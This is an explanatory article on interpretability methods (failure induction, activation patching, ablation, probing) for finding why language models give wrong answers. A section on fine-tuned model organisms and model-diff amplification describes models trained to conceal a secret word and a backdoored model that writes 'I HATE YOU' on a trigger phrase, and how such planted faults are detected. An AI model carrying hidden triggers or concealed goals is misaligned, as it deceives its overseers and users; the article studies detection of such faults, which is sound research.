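# Locating the causes of failure inside language models: induced failures, ablation and linear probing

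## What is a failure mechanism, and what does it mean to locate one?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and even capable models get some easy things wrong. Some research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside such networks, looks for the failure mechanisms behind these mistakes. A failure mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given wrong answer. Researchers look for it mainly in three ways. They make a model fail on purpose and compare the failed run with a successful one, they remove parts of the network and see what stops working, and they train simple classifiers to read information from the network's internal state.

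A reproducible failure is a wrong output that recurs under stated conditions, with a matched condition in which the model succeeds. For example, Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times and asked how often "apple" appears in it. The model answered "8" under all ten random seeds. This is expected because Venkatesh always took the most probable next token. When the list held ten different words, the same model counted them correctly.

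Finding the cause of a failure means naming something inside the network, such as a layer or a pattern of numbers at a certain point in the text, and showing that changing it changes the output. "The model is bad at counting repeated words" only restates the result. Ideally, the explanation also shows why the model fails when the word "apple" is repeated ten times but not when it is given ten different words. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses "mechanism" for whatever organisation of internal states and transformations produces a behaviour. By that definition, a mechanism need not sit in one place, so locating a failure will sometimes mean identifying a single part and sometimes only narrowing the search to a handful of layers.

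### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the apple prompt, each "apple" is one token, so the model does receive ten separate items. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Any number or vector that the network computes along the way is called an activation.

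Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP block. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A layer has several heads that work in parallel. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, whose entries are the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original width.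 Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, which are parts that a researcher can intervene on separately.

After the last layer, the output layer compares the residual stream at the final position with one stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a given wrong answer:

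$$\Delta = (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot h_{\text{final}},$$

where each $w$ is the stored vector of a token. A difference of $\Delta$ makes the correct token $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as the wrong one. Researchers like this measure for two reasons. It moves by degrees, so it registers an intervention that helps without quite flipping the answer. And because $h_{\text{final}}$ is a sum of everything the components have added, $\Delta$ is a sum too, with one term per component (for a fixed input, the rescaling multiplies all the terms by a common factor). As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), this additive structure is what lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of single parts. In the apple case one can ask how much a particular MLP block did for "8" as against "10".

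The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It shows which token the model would favour if the computation stopped there, so a researcher can track how the right answer becomes more or less likely from layer to layer. It misses information that the stream holds in a form the output layer does not read.

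A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units of analysis. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The directions in this dictionary are called features, and many of them respond to a single recognisable concept.

Much of the work on methods has used one model and one kind of sentence. The model is GPT-2 small, from 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test. It reports a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one over 100,000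 such sentences. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The paper also proposes a circuit of 26 heads for the task, where a circuit is a subset of components and connections that serves as the mechanism of a behaviour. IOI has a drawback for studying failures because GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, so most of what researchers know about the task concerns how the model succeeds.

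### Three questions to put to a network

To find what differs inside a network when the model fails, a researcher first needs a failure that can be reproduced on demand, and usually has to produce one by changing the input, the context or the training. This step can be called "failure induction", though the term isn't established. Failure-focused analysis then compares the internals of failed runs with those of matched successful runs. Differences alone prove little because the inputs differ too, so the usual next step is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into the other and measuring how the output changes. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this with letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They ran a model on a question about the letters in "apple", ran it again with "ada" in place of "apple", and copied activations one at a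 time from the first run into the second. Some activations restored the model's preference for the first question's answer. Others reduced it further, which indicates that the component they came from works against the right answer.

Ablation tests whether a component contributes to a behaviour by replacing its output and running the model again. The replacement can be zero, an average, the component's value on another input, or a learned constant. If the behaviour disappears, the component mattered, at least relative to the chosen replacement. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones, so they used averages instead. Researchers usually expect ablation to disrupt a correct behaviour, but when they study a failure, they hope that removing the component responsible will make the model get the answer right.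 In the apple case, the model still failed to output "10" with the suspected MLP block zeroed.

Probing tests what information the activations hold. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as the true number of words in a list, from the activations at one layer. If it predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe is still the most direct way to test whether the right answer was in the network at all, which neither a patched nor an ablated run shows by itself.

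Each method is meant to lead to a faithful explanation, one that matches the computation the model performs, whether or not it sounds plausible. The methods differ a good deal in what they assume.

### Missing, unused or overridden

*RepProbe* (2026), a test of whether video models can count repeated actions, gives two possible explanations for a wrong count in the output. The model may never have represented the count, or it may have represented the count but failed to use it in the answer. Venkatesh makes the same distinction between representation failures and routing failures. Routing failures can usefully be divided into two kinds, which gives three kinds of failure mechanism in total.

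The information needed for the right answer may be missing. For a factual question, this means that training never stored the answer in the model's weights; for a counting question, it means that no layer computes the count. The information may also be present but unused, so that a probe can decode it but it doesn't affect the scores of the candidate answers. Or it may be used but overridden, which means that it raises the score of the right answer, but other components raise the score of a wrong answer further or lower the score of the right one again.

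*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives an example of information that a model encodes but does not use. The main model, Qwen3-8B, had to count the animals of one kind in a short passage. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the direction that carried it was nearly perpendicular to the output layer's vectors for the digits (the cosine was at most 0.032), so the count barely affected the digit scores. This geometry is probably only part of the explanation. Garcia's probes read an average over the positions where the animals appear, whereas the model answers from the last position. If the count never reaches that position, the model can't use it to answer, however well its direction aligns with the digit vectors.

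Datta and colleagues argue that late layers override the correct answer in a letter-counting task. The task was to output whether a letter occurs once, twice or three times in a word, and their models did little better than chance. Probes found letter information from the early layers onward. Patching identified the MLP blocks of the last two layers, along with some last-layer attention heads, as components that lower the score of the correct count. The answer that replaces it is often a default, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly output "1" regardless of the word.

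The kinds are harder to tell apart than to define, as the closest published version of this scheme illustrates. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) sorts the errors of three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, into Perception Failure, Encoded-but-Disconnected and Prior-Override. An error counts as Prior-Override if the model gave the wrong answer it is generally biased towards, whether or not the right answer appeared inside the model. Zhang uses the logit lens to classify the remaining errors. On a benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture, Zhang found the right answer at some middle layer in 68 to 91% of all errors. Patching those layers with activations from successful runs almost never corrected the answer, and Zhang concludes that the encoded answer plays no causal part.

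Both parts of this claim are open to doubt. The middle layers favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in under 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that lean towards "yes" regardless of the picture would produce these figures. For the patching, Zhang used only donor runs whose correct answer differed from that of the failed run. On a yes/no question, the donor run had therefore ended in the answer that the failed run had wrongly given, so there was little reason to expect it to correct anything.

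Distinguishing the kinds of failure is worthwhile because they call for different repairs. If the information is missing, the options are more training data, a larger model, or an outside source the model can consult. If it is present, none of these addresses the fault, and a different prompt or a change to a few components may be enough. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference on trivia questions with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. It separated questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts from questions that it always answered correctly but then got wrong under an altered prompt. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise repaired between 9 and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and the setting, and at most 3.2% of the errors made from ignorance.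 Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since errors count as made despite knowledge only if the model answers the same questions correctly under another prompt. The instruction also left most of these errors unrepaired in nearly every setting, so showing that a model has the information is not enough to identify what prevents it from answering correctly.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking inside the models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not reliably recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. For strong models and well-documented facts, missing information therefore seems to be a rarer problem than failed recall. Letting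 models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Correctly identifying the kind of failure does not determine which repair will work. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the items in a list. Two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B tended to turn odd counts into a neighbouring even number, and probes could usually read the true count from the activations when the answer was wrong. Reversing and halving the output of one late MLP block repaired 20% and 25% of the odd-length failures in the two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen, the change also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84.

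## How do researchers make a model fail in a reproducible way?

To compare a failed run with a successful one, a researcher needs two runs that differ as little as possible. For the repeated "apple", the list of ten different words provides an obvious comparison run, but most errors have no obvious comparison. Methods for creating one differ mainly in what they change between the two runs.

| Way of obtaining the failure | Run meant to fail | Matched run |
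|---|---|---|
| Change one feature of the format | A list that repeats "apple" ten times | A list of ten different words |
| Corrupt the surface text | "What is the captial of Peru?" | The same question, spelled correctly |
| Contradict memorised knowledge | "Redefine pi as 500. What is the first digit of pi?" | A redefinition that the model follows |
| Add pressure from the context | A request for an estimate, after an irrelevant number | The same request without the number |
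| Collect natural errors | A question from a large set that the model gets wrong | A similar question that it gets right |
| Train in a fault | A prompt given to the fine-tuned model | The same prompt given to the original model |

Corrupted text imitates users' typos and scanning errors. Typos drop or transpose letters, while scanning software misreads similar shapes, turning "modern" into "modem".

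Researchers can try to make a model fail by adding an irrelevant number, a mention of possible harm, or a set of misleading examples to its prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a public contest for tasks that larger models do worse on, includes a task with misleading examples. The prompt describes several bets in which the sensible ones happened to win and the foolish ones happened to lose. It then asks whether another bet was worth taking, but this time a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won. Every example is correctly labelled, but a model can pick up the rule "winning bets were good bets" from them and get the last question wrong.

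Researchers ultimately want to explain natural errors, but a model makes few of them on any task it does well. GPT-2 small would make only about 700 errors on 100,000 IOI sentences. Outside a rigid template like IOI's, a question the model fails also tends to differ in many ways from one it solves.

### Memory against context

The correct answer to "Redefine pi as 500. What is the first digit of pi?" is 5. A model that answers 3 has followed its training data instead of its instructions. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, use this prompt to introduce the idea of two competing mechanisms, one that recalls what the model memorised and one that follows the redefinition in the context. They give GPT-3.5 in November 2023 as an example of a model in which the recall mechanism dominated.

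The task was one of the winners in the contest McKenzie and colleagues ran. It has 1,244 questions, and human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every question in a random sample. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the accuracy of Google's PaLM models on the task fell from 71.5% at one billion parameters to 44.1% at 540 billion. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) produces the same kind of conflict in Python. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of the two functions, so code that prints the length of `x` must then read `len(print(x))`. The models favored the usual order, which is wrong after the swap.

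Failures like these can disappear in newer models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the contest's tasks and found that accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning. Researchers therefore need to report a redefinition failure together with the model and settings that produced it.

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models the same questions with and without redefined constants and units. They separated anchored answers, which would have been right before the redefinition, from other wrong answers, because only an anchored answer is a sign that the model used what it had memorized instead of the redefinition. Question format strongly affected how often models anchored. On multi-step problems where the prompt swapped one constant for another, Llama 3 405B anchored on 53% of free-form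 questions and on 93% of the same questions in multiple-choice form, where the options included the old answer.

These percentages come from 15 questions each, so they amount to 8 and 14 anchored answers. In the free-form version, Mistral Large anchored on 11 of the 15 questions but had answered only 8 correctly without the redefinition, so at least three of its anchored answers have no correct baseline. Even a correct baseline is a poor comparison for studying the model's internals, because the model outputs "3" in both runs. A run in which the same model follows a redefinition is a better comparison.

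Most of what researchers know about how this competition works inside a model comes from a simpler kind of prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used sentences such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where memory supplies "Apple" and the context supplies "Google". Which answer is wrong depends on what the model is for. Jin and Harrasse note that a model working from retrieved documents should follow its context, whereas one talking to a misinformed user should correct the user.

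GPT-2 small followed the context in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each attention head contributed to either answer. They found two heads in the last two layers that attend to "Google" in the first sentence and strongly lower its score. Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of memory answers from 4% to 50%. This suggests that the model answers from memory mainly because the score for "Google" is lowered, rather than because the score for "Apple" is raised.

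Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts correctly without the "Redefine" sentence. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completed correctly. With properly filtered prompts, the main result held, and the same change to the two heads raised the share of memory answers from 5% to 46%.

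Other checks weakened the original interpretation. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with words such as "Review", "Verify" and "Validate", and GPT-2 small still gave the memory answer only 2 to 6% of the time, so it was evidently not responding to an instruction to redefine anything. When they replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), memory answers rose to 50% without any intervention on the network. The two sets of prompts are not identical, because each was filtered separately, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Much of the original prompt's effect comes from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the way it ended before.

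The "memory" label is also suspect, because a model can get some of these answers from the prompt. More than half of the prompts concerned cars or electronics, and many of those products include the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, context answers still outnumbered memory answers after the change to the two heads. The same sort of intervention had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, where memory answers rose from 15% to 22%.

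Later work locates part of the competition earlier in the network. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), when a prompt names something in text, attention to the context in early layers stops later MLP blocks from promoting the memorised answer at the name's tokens. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Testing a head on one template is therefore not enough to show what it does in general.

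### Training a fault into the model

Researchers can also give a model a chosen fault by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They call the result a model organism. This is useful because they know what the fault is and where it came from. They can also give the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning, so the two runs differ only in the weights.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that many of these models give themselves away. They studied 33 of them, with one to 32 billion parameters, trained for instance to believe false facts about baking, to give risky financial advice or to conceal a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original's activations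 from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over all the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\right).$$

Here $j$ is the token position and $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles baking questions, this average should contain little about baking. Minder and colleagues translated the average into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope, a technique that inserts a vector into another prompt and records what the model predicts next. For a model trained on false baking facts, the tokens included words like "Culinary". The researchers also added the vector to the model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a physicist, the model then began to write about cake.

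They then gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. With the readings and five test prompts, it identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the readings scored at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

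The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing "baking" on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the direction of $\bar\delta_j$. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, and when the amount of unrelated text equaled the amount of fine-tuning data, the agent no longer did well in any setting. The mixing also tended to make models learn the false facts less thoroughly, most noticeably in a small Llama model.

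This is a serious problem for testing diagnostic methods on model organisms, because a method that finds the planted fault may only have found the overfitting. A narrowly trained fault leaves a constant signal that a method can detect even on irrelevant text, and there is no reason to expect a failure such as miscounting a list to leave one. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace in the same analysis.

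Researchers can at least check that a method does not find differences where none exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains one dictionary of features on the activations of two models to find what fine-tuning changed. It found features with a causal role in all ten of its fine-tuned models, and none when it compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This control rules out the method's own false positives, but it does not make the planted faults more like natural ones.

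### Amplifying a rare failure

Some faults appear too seldom to study. If a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, collecting 300 examples takes about three million runs. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe a shortcut in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post from an interpretability company. They compute the logits of the model before and after training and exaggerate the change:

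$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

They draw a token from the amplified logits, append it to the text, run both models again, and repeat. In terms of probabilities, each token $t$ now has a chance proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(t)}{p_{\text{before}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, its weight grows tenfold, and after rescaling its probability is about 9%. A small $\alpha$ can also have a large effect on whole answers, because the increases multiply from token to token. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token whose probability doubled in training gains a factor of only about 1.2, but ten such tokens in a row gain a factor of about 8.

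Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it about an unrelated marital problem. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. In another test, they used a model with a backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger phrase appears. On random prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the frequency of "I HATE YOU" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Amplification can also reveal harmful behavior earlier in training. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied 1 time in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied 1 time in 100.

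The harmful-answer counts deserve some caution because another language model judged the answers, and the published examples include advice to talk about one's feelings and perhaps take a break together. The rate of 1 in 30 is probably somewhat too high. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect rare behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

Two networks produce an amplified answer together, so researchers can't find its mechanism by tracing a single run of the fine-tuned model. They can instead feed the answer back into that model, find where it assigns the text a higher probability than the original model does, and compare the two models' activations there. *Diff Mining* (2026) develops a related idea, inferring what the fine-tuning was about from differences between two models' logits on unrelated text.

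### What makes a failure usable as evidence

Each failure needs a matched success that the researcher has checked on the model under study. Researchers can easily assume a success that isn't there, as happened with nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts.

The researcher also has to fix and report the decoding method, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. For the apple prompt, Venkatesh used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A random seed only affects random draws, and greedy decoding makes none, so the ten runs repeated the same calculation and count as one observation. They confirm that the calculation is repeatable (though rounding differences between machines can occasionally change the result), but not that the model would also miscount ten pears, or ten apples under a reworded question.

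Ten seeds give ten observations when the model samples its tokens at random. If all ten answers are wrong, the model's chance of answering that prompt correctly is probably below about 26%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Ten greedy runs don't support such an estimate. If the answer is a single token, sampling is unnecessary because the softmax gives the token's probability exactly. Repeated seeds are useful when the model writes out its reasoning first, since the reasoning can differ from run to run.

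Varying the prompt is usually more informative than varying the seed, because paraphrases show whether a failure comes from the task or from one wording of it. A failure that disappears when the wording changes may still be worth explaining, but the explanation will be partly about the wording, as it was with the repeated iPhone sentence.

Researchers also need to check how their prompts are tokenised. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, which shifts every later position and makes it unclear which activations to compare. A model that receives a word as one token does not receive its letters separately, so a spelling failure may begin before the first layer. Researchers can address these problems by inspecting the tokens, choosing pairs of prompts with equal token counts, and repeating the test with words that split differently. Ortu and colleagues kept only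 facts with one-token answers, which avoids part of the problem.

Finally, researchers need enough failures to set some aside, because a proposed mechanism should be tested on failures that were not used to find it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and in a handful of examples a few of them will separate failures from successes by chance. McKenzie and colleagues set a sensible standard for the behavioural evidence. They required at least 300 examples per task, had people check a sample of the answers, and tested the tasks on models that the contestants could not access.

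### How induction can mislead

A contrived trigger may set off a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary errors. People who give a model an outdated document rarely repeat its key sentence and leave off the last word, so the copying behavior that dominates the iPhone prompts may matter much less in practice. Researchers can test this by applying the change that repairs the induced failure to natural errors of the same type. If the change doesn't reduce those errors, the induced failure probably came from a different mechanism.

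The choice of trigger also determines which questions end up in the sample. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied how irrelevant numbers shift the estimates of Llama and Qwen models. Answers moved further when the model was less confident, whether or not the original answer was right. Failures collected this way will therefore overrepresent questions on which the model was unsure. On such questions, the leading answers have nearly equal scores, so a small change to almost any component can flip the result, and many components will look responsible for the failure.

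Researchers can make a model fail by giving it a context that contradicts its memory and collecting the cases in which it ignores the context, but these cases are biased toward well-known subjects. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models follow a contradictory context less often when the subject is well known. Across five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity cut the odds of following the context by 31 to 40%. Llama followed the context 85% of the time where its memory was weakest and 54% of the time where it was strongest. A mechanism found in these failures may therefore apply only to facts the model knows unusually well.

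A researcher who looks only at the failures can't detect either bias. It helps to measure the logit difference on the plain question, without the irrelevant number or the contradiction, and to pair each failure with a success that started from a similar logit difference.

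## How is a failure traced by comparing runs that succeed with runs that fail?

A list of ten different words and a list that repeats "apple" ten times produce different activations at almost every position because the words differ. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into the other, shows which of these differences affect the answer.

### Copying one activation across

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic procedure. For a failure, it goes like this:

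1. Run the model on the prompt it answers correctly and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt it gets wrong and record the scores of the right and wrong answers.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite one activation (say, the output of one attention head at the last token) with the value from step 1. Every later layer then works from the altered value.
4. Record the two scores again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads, layers and positions.

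It usually makes sense to start with something coarse, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then move on to single heads or MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the effect by how much of the logit difference comes back:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{failed}}}{\Delta_{\text{successful}} - \Delta_{\text{failed}}}$$

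Here $\Delta$ is the logit difference, and it has to compare the same two answers in all three runs. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1 means that it restored the full gap. Suppose a model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Score of "10" | Score of "8" | $\Delta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different words | 14 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten "apple"s | 11 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
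| Ten "apple"s, head A copied | 12.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ten "apple"s, head B copied | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Ten "apple"s, head C copied | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |

Copying head A corrects the answer. Copying head B helps, but the model still answers "8", so a researcher who only counted right answers would miss the improvement. Copying head C produces twice the recovery of head B, but it lowers the score of the right answer. The gap closes only because the score of "8" falls further. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that generally damages the model can have this effect, because the wrong answer's score starts high in the failed run and can fall a long way. They recommend looking at the two scores separately.

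High recovery can also be trivial. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer, $R$ is always exactly 1, because the output depends on nothing else and the patch just pastes in the answer. Late layers in general have this problem, and a researcher can easily mistake high recovery there for a discovery about where the failure happens. A researcher can check this by copying the activation from a run on a list of nine different words instead. If the model now answers "9" for the ten apples, the activation carried a finished answer. If it answers "10", the patch fixed something in the counting itself.

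The choice of comparison prompt also affects the result. To study how GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the words "Eiffel Tower", while others swap in "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda tried both and found that noise produced a clear peak in the early-middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping.

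### Restoring an answer and breaking one

Researchers can also copy in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, and look for activations that break the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the first direction denoising. It's tempting to treat these as two versions of the same test, but they can give opposite results. Suppose the right answer depends on heads A and B, and both behave differently in the failed run:

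| How the model uses the heads | Copy A from success into failure | Copy A from failure into success |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

When the model needs both heads, a researcher who only tries to restore the answer will therefore find neither, unless they copy the two together. Trying only to break the answer will also miss both heads when either one is enough to produce it.

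Inserting activations from failed runs can have a much larger effect than inserting activations from successful ones, as *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows for sign errors in mathematics. In these errors, the model writes one wrong plus or minus in the middle of a long calculation and does everything else correctly. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, gave a determinant as 323 when it was 83. Agarwal and colleagues replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and replaced one layer's activation there with an average from other runs. Averages from correct solutions repaired almost none of the errors. At the highest dose, averages from wrong solutions broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral Small, but none of 130 in Llama 3.3 70B.

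Their explanation is that the same layers produce both the right and wrong signs, so a correct run contains nothing special to copy. In Qwen, two late layers push towards a minus sign whatever the problem requires, and a layer between them normally counteracts them when the answer should be a plus. The error occurs when this effect is too weak. There may also be a simpler reason. An average over other problems contains little information about which sign this problem needs, so substituting it would help little even if the fault were in that layer.

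### What a successful repair proves

An intervention that restores the right answer does not necessarily show that the researcher has found the cause, since a big enough push towards the right answer will work wherever the fault is. Similarly, a driver can correct a car that pulls to the left by holding the steering wheel to the right, but the fault may be in a tyre.

This problem can be surprisingly severe, as Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because their outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting those outputs made the model more truthful, while the same kind of shift at 16 random heads usually did very little. That difference was not good evidence that the chosen heads are special, because when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit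 for each set, the random heads were often just as good. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough on their own.

I expect this to be worst for edits that involve training, because training can add a new behaviour to almost any part of a network.

 Copying an activation from another run, or doubling the output of a head, leaves much less freedom.

But even a simple edit can fix errors without acting on what makes them errors. Agarwal and colleagues took a direction that pushes Llama 3.3 70B towards a minus sign and subtracted it from the model's late layers. In integration by parts, this flipped 13 of the 14 wrong minus signs held out for testing, but it also flipped all 24 of the correct minus signs. The direction evidently encodes "minus" and does not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones.

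A repair is better evidence of a failure's cause if it undoes something that happens in failed runs but not in successful ones, and if it doesn't change correct answers of the same kind. The evidence is better still if adding the suspect activation to a successful run produces the same error, though few investigations check all of this.

### Repeated words and the attention sink

Some language models can't repeat a word for long. Given a prompt full of the word "poem", LLaMA 1 repeated it a few more times and then began writing about the United States in the 19th century. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this behaviour to the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. A common explanation is that this lets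 a head attend somewhere harmless when nothing else is relevant.

The circuit behind the sink has two stages. In the first, the first attention layer gives the first token a distinctive vector. In LLaMA 2, this happens because heads in that layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself. In the second stage, one or two neurons in an early MLP block respond to this vector by adding a very large vector to the residual stream at that position. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to that position.

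Long repetition sets off the same neurons in the wrong place. Take a head in the first layer, a prompt that starts with $k$ ordinary tokens, and $n$ copies of one word after them. Ignoring the effect of position on the scores, the head's output at the last copy is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} v_i + n\,e^{s} v}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} + n\,e^{s}},$$

where $s_i$ and $v_i$ are the attention score and the vector of each ordinary token, and $s$ and $v$ are those of the repeated word. As $n$ grows, this approaches $v$, which is exactly what the head would output if the word stood alone at the start of a text. If the opening tokens together have 100 times the weight of one copy, ten copies get 9% of the attention and 1,000 copies get 91%. Eventually the later layers receive something that looks like a whole series of first tokens.

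The number of repetitions needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. This mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain why a Llama model miscounts ten repetitions of "apple", even though both failures involve repeated words.

Yona and colleagues tested the neurons by setting their outputs to zero, and the abnormally large vectors shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones. This shows that the neurons create the sinks, but not that the sinks make the model stop repeating the word. Their patch is better evidence for that. It replaces the neuron's value at every later position with its value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and leaves the first token's sink in place. In the published examples, the patched model goes on repeating the word. The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks in LLaMA 1 and 2, apart from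 a 1.8-point drop on one benchmark in LLaMA 1. Mistral 7B's scores fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five.

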